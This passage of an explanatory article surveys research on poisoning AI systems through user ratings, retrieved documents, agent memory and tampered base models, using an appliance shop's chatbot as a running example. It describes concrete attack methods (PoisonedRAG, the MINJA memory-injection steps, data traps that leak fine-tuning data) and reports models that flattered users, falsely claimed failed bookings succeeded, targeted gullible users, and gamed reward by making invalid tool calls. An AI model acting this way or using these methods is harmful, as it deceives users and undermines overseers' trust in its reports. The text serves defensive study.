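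This step was easier for the attacker in *Best-of-Venom* because his answers also went into the main model's fine-tuning data. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for the reward model and the main model weakened the attack. The shop could similarly use rated conversations only for the reward model and keep them out of its fine-tuning set.

The shop's nightly script currently does the reverse. It fine-tunes directly on well-rated conversations, which is neither KTO nor DPO, so the percentages above don't directly apply. But it trains the model to reproduce whatever answer the customer approved, and a customer can get a model to write almost anything by asking.

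A customer might use ratings to try to make the shop's assistant recommend a particular repair firm. If the assistant normally retrieves a list of firms and picks one, his task looks much like the multiple-choice test, and a few hundred ratings might change which one it picks. If the assistant has no list and he wants it to mention the firm unprompted, the open-ended results suggest he would probably fail. The shop can reduce the risk in the first case by having ordinary code choose the firm from an approved list.

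### Defences from 2026

Newer defences mostly address an attacker with different powers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset, and notes that a flipped label's effect on the finished model is indirect and hard to predict. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels, including ones an attacker chose carefully.

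That would suit a company worried about a dishonest paid rater, who falsely labels prompts and answers that somebody else produced. A customer who plays the random-choice game adds new examples instead. The company could treat each of them as a reversed label, but it would have to guess how many there are. The method also needs comparisons, which the shop's thumbs buttons don't provide.

The same paper cites a proof, apparently by Nika and colleagues (2025), that an attacker who adds comparisons may need a large number of them to steer a model. This is consistent with the experiments that succeeded with a few hundred examples, because proofs of this kind concern a mathematical model of training, while the experiments measured particular behaviours. Some of those behaviours, like skipping a certificate check, differed only slightly from what the model already did.

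## How do feedback pipelines go wrong without an attacker?

Honest customers can also push a model in a harmful direction. Suppose a customer tells the appliance shop's assistant that her warranty must still cover the dishwasher she rewired herself. The assistant agrees, and she clicks thumbs-up. A week later the shop rejects her claim, but its log still holds a good rating for a wrong answer. She rated the answer on how it looked because she couldn't yet know whether it was true.

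### What a rating rewards

People tend to rate answers higher when they take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Sycophantic answers agree with or flatter the user too readily. Participants rated these answers as higher quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

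Ratings from a live product show a related pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to hand over personal decisions. Users clicked thumbs-up more often than average when that potential was moderate or severe. This is only a correlation among conversations that users chose to rate, and some people may want to be told what to do.

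Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a company trains on such preferences. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(kr), where r is the answer's reward and k sets how hard training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the user has stated a false belief and the model agrees with it with probability p. If m₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers and m₀ the average for correcting ones, the probability after training is

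p′ = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model agrees 20% of the time and m₁ is twice m₀, one round of training raises the rate to 33%. If customers' tastes stay the same and the company collects new ratings and trains from the latest model each round, the rate rises to 50% after the second round and 67% after the third. Customers also see fewer corrections each round, so they have fewer chances to reward one.

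Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one, and had a model produce 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Correcting replies scored higher on most prompts, but a customer with a misconception can't tell whether her prompt is one of them.

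The problem may be worse for thumbs buttons than for paid raters, because the person clicking the button is always the one who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the same person does both, since that person is likely to believe the mistake in the prompt.

### Training on hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind of training in a live product. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one in 1,000. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried three weightings, each on at least a million prompts.

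| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about one extra heart per 3,600 replies, and it came with a large drop in the helpfulness score. Users often gave a heart as they were leaving, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The trained models learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages it couldn't interpret.

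The heart predictor had looked very reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts from users. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts. Once it trained the chatbot to do so, hearts increased as predicted, and each heart became weaker evidence of a useful answer.

The predictor also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this bias. A company that trained only on heart reactions would have nothing to counteract it.

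### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of its two accounts, OpenAI said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

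The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the mechanism in more detail. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

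OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weight it gave to the ratings or a comparison with a model trained without them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

Results from OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, included none that tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new model with the rest, the small group with the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and by which of two answers people prefer. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on both measures, so the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal.

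Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between those impressions and the good test results, and it released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

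OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. That may be the hardest promise to keep. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, are much harder to predict from a reply than heart reactions are.

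### Harm to a few susceptible users

The GPT-4o update changed the model for everyone, so people noticed within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training on ratings can also produce harmful behaviour that only a few users see.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They trained it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process. There were four settings:

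- A user talks to a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it.
- A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged urges it should have discouraged. The booking assistant told users that failed bookings had gone through, because users gave it poor ratings when it admitted an error. In the third setting, the model left out the risks, and in the fourth it agreed with extreme views.

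In those runs every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement of harmful urges. Background notes in the context described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The trained model encouraged those urges in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes distinguished the two groups in other ways, so it did not depend on describing users as gullible.

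The other 98% of ratings gave little protection because they concerned users with different backgrounds. The result works like a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by a type of user. Feedback from paid raters is less exposed to this problem because the model usually has no information about them, whereas an assistant with memory may have a great deal of information about the customer who is about to rate it.

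Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching. In the therapy setting, the filter recognised harmful conversations well, but training on the borderline ones it let through still taught the model to produce some that the filter would have rejected.

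Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the change. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently than it had before training. Adding safety data improved the therapy models' scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was fixed.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote them to reward harmful answers, and concede that their third setting is unrealistic, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users rate this way. It does show what repeated training on such ratings can do to models of up to 27 billion weights. Apart from the added safety data, the runs also lacked the competing rewards that OpenAI and Meta use, and a strong reward for accuracy might have prevented some of the behaviour.

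### Retraining every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on live use far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. It first did this with Tab, its autocomplete model, which learned from the suggestions users accepted or rejected. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described the same approach for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and tests the result. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant regressions, and the whole cycle takes about five hours.

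In an A/B test, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. A user keeping code is better evidence of its quality than a thumbs-up, since the code usually has to run, but it isn't proof. Code that skips a certificate check still runs, and a user who doesn't notice the flaw will keep it.

Jackson and colleagues report two faulty incentives. One arose because the pipeline originally threw away any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. The team fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as bad.

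The other fault came from a reward that depended partly on the edits the model made. The model couldn't lose points for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Questions are often the right response to a vague request, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The team's monitoring showed a steep fall in the share of responses with edits, and they changed the reward to stop the decline. They don't explain how they noticed the broken calls or how long either problem lasted.

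Both faults came from the code that turned user sessions into rewards, and neither required a user to give a misleading rating. The appliance shop could easily make a similar mistake. If its script dropped every conversation that ended with a transfer to a human, training would never penalise a needless transfer, and the assistant might learn to transfer any question likely to earn a thumbs-down.

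Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because people trying to finish a task will object. This is reasonable for a missing edit, which the user sees at once, but less convincing when a model pleases the user with a wrong answer about a warranty. Frequent updates also leave less time for complaints to arrive. OpenAI watched its GPT-4o update for two days before acting, and a company that updates its model every five hours could have released nine more versions in that time.

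### Telling drift from an attack

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with agencies in the US, the UK and New Zealand, advises organisations to re-test a model whenever user feedback goes into it and to protect that feedback as carefully as other training data. The guidance also covers data drift, a gradual change in the data a system handles. According to CPO Magazine, it distinguishes drift from poisoning by speed, since drift slowly reduces accuracy while poisoning causes sharp spikes.

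How quickly a model's behavior changes is a poor guide to whether someone attacked its feedback pipeline. GPT-4o changed over two days with no attacker involved, and a patient attacker could spread ratings over months.

Finding where a behaviour is concentrated can help trace its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. Uses of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When staff investigated a further rise, they found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as everything else. A fashion among users would probably have spread more evenly. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit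 had also spread to responses without that personality, and OpenAI found many uses of these words in model-written examples it had reused for fine-tuning.

An attack is more likely to be concentrated among a small group of raters. If a few new accounts supplied most of the thumbs-up ratings for one repair firm, using nearly identical prompts, the shop should suspect them. It could retrain a copy of the model without their ratings. If the preference for that firm disappears, those accounts caused it, and otherwise something else did. The test wouldn't show whether the accounts intended an attack, because the susceptible 2% in the Williams experiment would produce much the same result without attacking anything.

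Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot from March 2016, is the usual historical example of users corrupting a model, but nobody outside the company knows how much it learned from them. Tay posted racist and sexist messages within a day, and Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it didn't describe. Tay's website had claimed that chatting with Tay made it smarter, but The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that users could make it repeat a message just by telling it to, which requires no learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says Tay went on to generate offensive messages of its own. Microsoft's post doesn't say whether conversations changed Tay's weights, a stored list of phrases or only its next reply.

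Whether the cause is drift or an attack, the shop should first stop training, restore the last good version and keep the data for investigation. If it was an attack, the shop should then exclude the accounts responsible and find out why so few of them had so much influence. If it was drift, deleting ratings achieves little because honest customers will keep supplying similar ones, so the shop has to change what it rewards. For example, it could hold back ratings of answers about warranties until it has decided the claims, then train only on the answers that turned out to be right.

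## Can stored documents and memories be poisoned without retraining?

The appliance shop's assistant can start giving different answers even after the shop switches off its nightly training script. The model reads passages from the document store each time it answers, so anyone who adds a false passage can change the next answer without changing the weights. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines the attack as making the program search D ∪ P instead of D, where D is the original store and P is the attacker's documents. The search method and the model stay the same.

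Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, showed how quickly a planted web page can affect public chatbots. He spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool ... He Succeeded* (2026). The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews as systems that repeated it. They probably found the page through web search, since training and releasing a model usually takes much longer than a day. Germain also chose an easy subject, because no honest page was likely to contradict him.

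### Getting retrieved and being believed

A false passage changes an answer only if the search retrieves it for that question and the model then follows it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed an attack to meet both conditions. Each of their texts began with the target question, because no other text is closer in meaning to it, and continued with an invented passage of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer. They had GPT-4 write the passage and checked that a model would give the wrong answer when given only that passage.

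Researchers chose 100 target questions for each of three document stores, which held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. After they added five poisoned texts per question, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively.

The size of the store gave little protection because the program reads only the k passages closest to the question. A poisoned passage p gets into the context for question q whenever

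similarity(q, p) > similarity(q, the kth-closest genuine passage)

Adding a million passages on other subjects doesn't change the right-hand side.

Texts that met only one condition mostly failed. The question on its own was almost always retrieved, but it produced the wrong answer only 2% to 6% of the time. A string of characters designed to force the wrong answer was never retrieved, and succeeded 1% to 2% of the time. The invented passage on its own did better than either, succeeding 57% to 100% of the time, since a passage on the right subject often matches the question.

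The set-up favoured the attacker, however, because the program retrieved five passages and the attacker had supplied five. Those five could fill the context, leaving no other passage to contradict them.

### One document against newer models

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) allowed the attacker one document of at most 100 words. The program still retrieved five passages, so the model would usually see other text too. They used only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, and compared five ways of writing the document. The table shows how often four of the eight models gave the wrong answer, averaged over three sets of 100 questions.

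| What the document does | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer, as in PoisonedRAG | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| Supports it with invented experts | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
| Instructs the model to give it | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |
| Presents it as a recent update | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |
| Names the right answer and denies it | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |

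Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against every kind of document. GPT-5.5 resisted most kinds better than GPT-5.2 but still accepted most false updates. Companies use retrieval so that a model will prefer new information to what it learned in training, and a false update looks just like a real one.

These rates may be somewhat too high, because an attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Newer models may do this more often when two sources disagree.

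Defences that act after retrieval gave uneven protection. One has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge before answering. It cut the success rate of every attack on GPT-5.2 to between 4% and 12%, but left rates of 31% to 77% on GPT-5-mini. It would also suit the appliance shop poorly, because the model has no independent knowledge of the shop's refund policy. Another defence answers from separate groups of passages and takes a vote, which works only while accurate passages outnumber false ones. It held attack success rates to between 3% and 44%.

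Preprocessing in a real document store can also hinder an attacker. *Confundo* (2026) notes that earlier attacks worked only on documents short enough to escape it. Splitting a long document may separate the text that matches the question from the false claim, and even slight rephrasing could halve an attack's success. *Confundo* therefore trains a model to write text that survives preprocessing. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also uses one document per question, and revises the document if it fails to produce the wrong answer. A company therefore can't rely on preprocessing as a defence.

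### Text that acts in later sessions

Memory poisoning happens when text from one session enters an assistant's saved notes and changes its behaviour in later sessions, so an attacker needs to get text into the notes only once.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways that text gets into memory:

- The model follows an instruction to remember something.
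- The model applies a standing rule, such as to save anything relevant.
- The program summarises a long conversation to save space.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a procedure for next time.

In one study, researchers put malicious text in web pages, emails, files and other material that two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, had to process. Across 3,240 test cases, they checked whether the text got into the agents' memory, and then whether it affected a later session.

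| Agent | Malicious text saved | Later session affected, if saved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives complete success in about 5% of cases for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both ran on the same model, so the gap comes from how the programs handle memory. Hermes's design is more useful for long tasks but easier to poison, because it saves more freely and puts its memory into the context at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent chooses to.

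A poisoned entry can stay in memory for a long time. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction planted through an email in the first session was still in one program's context before the twentieth session, because that program always includes its core notes. Another program retrieved a harmless fact and then added the conversations linked to it, one of which contained the poisoned content. A poisoned entry can therefore reach the model even if it doesn't match the user's question.

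*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that, without defences, poisoned memories moved 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Poisoned entries from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user's own messages.

### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

In some systems, one user can poison another's answers just by asking questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called MINJA. It targets agents that save each question with their reasoning and later retrieve similar cases as examples to follow.

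Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to return patient B's records when someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false claim that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, fetches B's data, and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question several times, shortening the claim each time until it is gone. The agent retrieves its earlier cases and keeps substituting B for A, so its memory ends up holding an ordinary question about A followed by the wrong reasoning. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent follows that example and returns B's records.

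On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the result the attacker wanted. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for an online shopping agent.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded far less often when the memory already held legitimate entries. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on an empty memory and less than 7% of the time when the memory contained six legitimate entries, two of them about the victim. The rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three.

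The retest covered one pair of patients and used at most four attack questions, while Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 per pair. It also chose memories by comparing spelling rather than meaning. The two studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. Dong and colleagues found that the attack's success rate on patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of other users' questions rose from 25 to 100, though it stayed above 80% for medications and shopping. Honest records seem to protect best when they closely match the victim's question, so a patient nobody has asked about before would be easier to target.

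MINJA also requires a memory shared between users. If the appliance shop keeps each customer's notes separate, one customer can't poison another's this way. But if it saves resolved tickets in the common document store, those tickets also act as shared memory.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses have already tried to plant promotional instructions in the memory of people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools make such buttons easy to add to a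 website.

The count shows that companies are attempting this, but not that it works. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any recommendation changed. It demonstrated the technique on a fictional website and confirmed that the note appeared in the assistant's memory. Its examples of harm, such as a firm losing its savings on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Microsoft also says that success varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in several cases.

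### How one wrong answer becomes a source

An assistant can poison its own stored records without an attacker. Suppose the shop accepts returns of new dishwashers for 60 days but of refurbished ones for only 14. A customer asks whether she can return a refurbished machine after a month. The program had split the policy document between the two rules, and it retrieves only the passage about new machines, so the assistant says yes. She thanks it, and the program saves the question and the wrong answer as a resolved ticket.

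A week later, another customer asks almost the same thing. The saved ticket ranks first because, like Zou and colleagues' texts, it opens with nearly the same question. The assistant repeats the answer, cites the ticket, and saves a second one. After five such conversations, saved tickets can fill all five places in the context, so the correct rule no longer reaches the model even if an engineer has since repaired the split document.

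Then a staff member writing a help page searches for past cases. She finds five tickets, all marked resolved, that give the 60-day rule for refurbished machines, and she publishes it. The assistant can now cite an official page. All five tickets came from one mistake, though they looked like independent confirmation. A defence based on voting would make this worse, because the tickets would outnumber the policy.

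The shop can break the loop by saving in each ticket a link to the document the answer relied on. When a later question matches the ticket, the program should follow the link and give the model the current document instead of the old answer. If the ticket has no link, or links only to another ticket, the program shouldn't use the ticket as evidence.

Agents that write their own procedures have a similar loop. Hermes assumes a procedure works if a run finishes without an error, and it bases later revisions on that procedure, including any bad step. Dash and colleagues got a malicious step into a saved procedure in 58% of tests. They warn that repeated use would strengthen the step, but they infer this from the design, because each test checked only one later session.

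### Keeping false entries out

Restricting what can write to a store is the most direct remedy. The shop could let only named staff add documents to the main store, keep customers' uploads out of it, and save only a few kinds of note in memory, such as a customer's model number. The gap between OpenClaw and Hermes suggests that saving less makes a large difference, though the two programs also retrieve memories differently. These restrictions won't stop an authorised manufacturer from sending a manual with an error in it.

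Labeling each entry with its source helps with that case. The program can then rank the shop's own policy above a customer's upload, and staff can later find everything from the same source. Ordinary code should attach the label when the text arrives, before the program mixes the text with anything else in the context. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking sources this way but didn't test it.

Reviewing entries before saving them has been unreliable in tests. Sunil and colleagues had a model help score each entry for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were malicious entries with a perfect trust score. The best prompt-injection detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of entries that contained obvious commands but only 42.5% of those written as plausible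 facts. A person could do better by checking a proposed refund rule against the actual policy, but the shop couldn't afford to have someone check every note.

Expiry limits how long a bad entry lasts. It would eventually have removed the mistaken tickets, provided the assistant hadn't kept creating new ones. Expiry does little against a deliberate attacker, who can plant an entry just before the victim asks. Sunil and colleagues built a system that trusts older entries less, but their experiments never really tested it.

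Users can also check the memory themselves. Microsoft's Copilot lets people see and delete their saved memories, so they can remove a note about a "trusted source" they never chose. Other harmful notes look innocent. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes how a planted preference for short answers can lead an assistant to omit a safety warning in a later session without saying anything false. A customer who found that note would probably assume she had set the preference herself, so the program should show where each note came from and when it was saved. She also can't inspect the shared tickets, which remain the shop's responsibility.

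### Undoing the damage

*MemAudit* (2026) notes that most defences try to prevent poisoning, and few identify which memory caused a harmful answer. If the shop logs the passages used for each answer, it can start by rerunning the question, leaving out one passage each time. When several false passages agree, it has to remove them together, because the answer may not change while any of them remains.

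| Step | Bad document or memory | Bad training run |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Rerun the question without the suspect entries | Retrain a copy without the suspect examples |
| Remove it | Delete the entry, its embedding and anything written from it | Restore an earlier model, or remove the examples and retrain |
| Check the repair | Ask the question again in several ways | Repeat the full set of tests, which may miss a backdoor |
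| What the company may lose | Good entries, if it restores an old copy of the whole store | Everything the model has learned since the earlier version |

Deleting everything that came from a document can take much longer than deleting the document itself. In the refund example, the shop would have to repair the split policy, delete five tickets and correct the help page. It would also have to check customers' stored memories for notes about 60-day returns and contact the people who received the wrong answer.

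The store is still much easier to repair than the model, but correcting it may not be enough. If the nightly script has already fine-tuned the model on those five conversations, the model might keep promising 60 days. When the shop finds a false entry, it should therefore stop the script before the next run and keep every conversation that used that entry out of the training data.

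## Can poisoning make a model leak?

An attacker can poison a model to steal other people's data, as well as to mislead customers with a false refund rule. If the appliance shop's nightly script trains on conversations, an attacker could write messages that make the model memorize more of what other customers wrote, then ask the trained model for it. The poison can also come from a model the shop downloads, or from web text that the shop's model supplier trained on.

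| What the attacker poisons | Who could do it | Whose data leaks | How he collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Anyone whose text enters the training set | Other people in the same training set, or in a later one | He prompts the trained model |
| A base model that others download | Its publisher, or someone who uploads an altered copy | The company that fine-tunes it, and its customers | He prompts the tuned model or reads its weights |
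| Pretraining text, to plant a backdoor | Anyone whose pages reach the corpus | Anyone whose data shares a context with the trigger | He puts the trigger in the context |

### Poisoned examples that expose other records

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022) that an attacker can make a secret easier to find without knowing what it is. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and a canary, which was a 125-token passage followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker knew the passage but not the number. The attacker added 64 copies of the passage followed by zeros, which taught the model to predict zeros and give every other number a very low probability. This made the effect of the one genuine example easier to detect.

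To find the number, the attacker ranked all million possibilities by the probability the model gave them. The attack worked better when the attacker also trained similar models without the canary and compared their probabilities with the target model's, because any model gives a number like 123456 a fairly high probability. The table gives the average exposure, which can be at most about 19.9 bits here.

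| What the attacker does | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Ranks the numbers by the model's probabilities | 3.1 bits |
| Also compares with models that never saw the canary | 7.4 bits |
| Also adds 64 poisoned passages | 9.2 bits |
| Also chooses unusual text to precede the secret | 11.4 bits |

The last two steps together cut the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230. For the final step, the attacker needs some control over where the victim writes, for example by designing the form she fills in.

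A customer with only a chat window couldn't carry out this attack, because it requires the model's probability for each of a million numbers. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) had the model write the number out instead. Their attacker added up to 100 short, harmless-looking texts to the training data, each ending in a made-up number, so that the model would learn to memorise numbers in that position. They then fine-tuned the model on the Enron emails plus a victim's 12-digit number, which appeared twice in most tests.

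Without poisoning, the model never produced the victim's number. With 50 poisoned sentences on unrelated subjects, a model with 2.8 billion weights produced all 12 digits in about 10% of training runs. When the victim's number followed a short biography and the attacker used an invented biography of someone else, the rate rose to about 40%, and the best set-ups reached 80%. The attacker didn't need the victim's exact biography to extract the number, since prompts with changed names and details worked better than the original. Removing duplicates from the training data wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker can word each poisoned text differently.

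Timing limits the attack. The poison had to come before the secret in training, though it could come long before. A model poisoned a third of the way through pretraining still leaked 30% of secrets when 10,000 steps of clean training separated the poison from the secrets. But the extraction rate fell to zero if training continued for 1,000 clean steps after the secret. The main results come from prompting the model right after it was trained on the secret, which an outsider could rarely arrange.

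Panda and colleagues tested models of up to 6.9 billion weights and found that larger ones were more vulnerable. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) reports increased leakage in Llama models of up to 13 billion weights, including when the victim trains only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). In that test, however, the attacker changes the training procedure to push the model away from the poisoned examples while it learns the rest normally. A contractor who runs the shop's fine-tuning could make this change, but a customer couldn't.

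### Base models that capture fine-tuning data

A company that downloads a free model and fine-tunes it on its own computers may think its data never leaves the building. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered a model's weights so that fine-tuning would store individual training examples in them, almost like files. They call the altered units data traps. In the simplest version, a trap takes an input x and computes

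h = max(0, w · x + b)

The attacker sets the weights w and b so that h is above zero for very few inputs. When one training example x̂ does activate the trap, the training step changes the weights by

Δw = −η × g × x̂ and Δb = −η × g

where η is the learning rate and g measures how strongly the loss depends on h. The attacker knows the starting values because he chose them. If he can read the finished weights, he divides one change by the other:

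Δw / Δb = x̂

If x̂ was (0.2, 0.7) and η × g was 10, then w changed by (−2, −7) and b by −10, and dividing the change in w by the change in b gives (0.2, 0.7).

Later examples would normally overwrite this record. To prevent this, the attacker arranges for g to be large and positive, so that the same training step pushes h to zero for every future input and preserves the record for the rest of training.

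Feng and Tramèr built traps into BERT, an older model that developers mostly use to classify text, and fine-tuned it on a public set of questions. They recovered several of the questions almost word for word, including one about how to work out the date of Easter. The traps made the model less accurate and sometimes failed to close, which could ruin the fine-tuning run. The attack requires the victim to train all the weights and the attacker to be able to read them afterwards, for example because the victim publishes the model. With access only to the model's answers, Feng and Tramèr could recover whole inputs from simple networks but not from BERT.

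They could, however, determine with certainty whether a chosen example was in the fine-tuning data. A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes a subtler way to make this test more accurate on language models. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker first makes the base model memorise the texts he wants to check. Fine-tuning on other data makes the model forget them, so any text it still predicts unusually well was probably in the victim's data.

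Data traps also weaken a common argument for loose differential privacy guarantees. Some developers accept an ε above 8 because real attacks usually extract much less information than the guarantee permits, but Feng and Tramèr measured leakage close to the permitted maximum when the model had been tampered with.

### Asking the tuned model for its training questions

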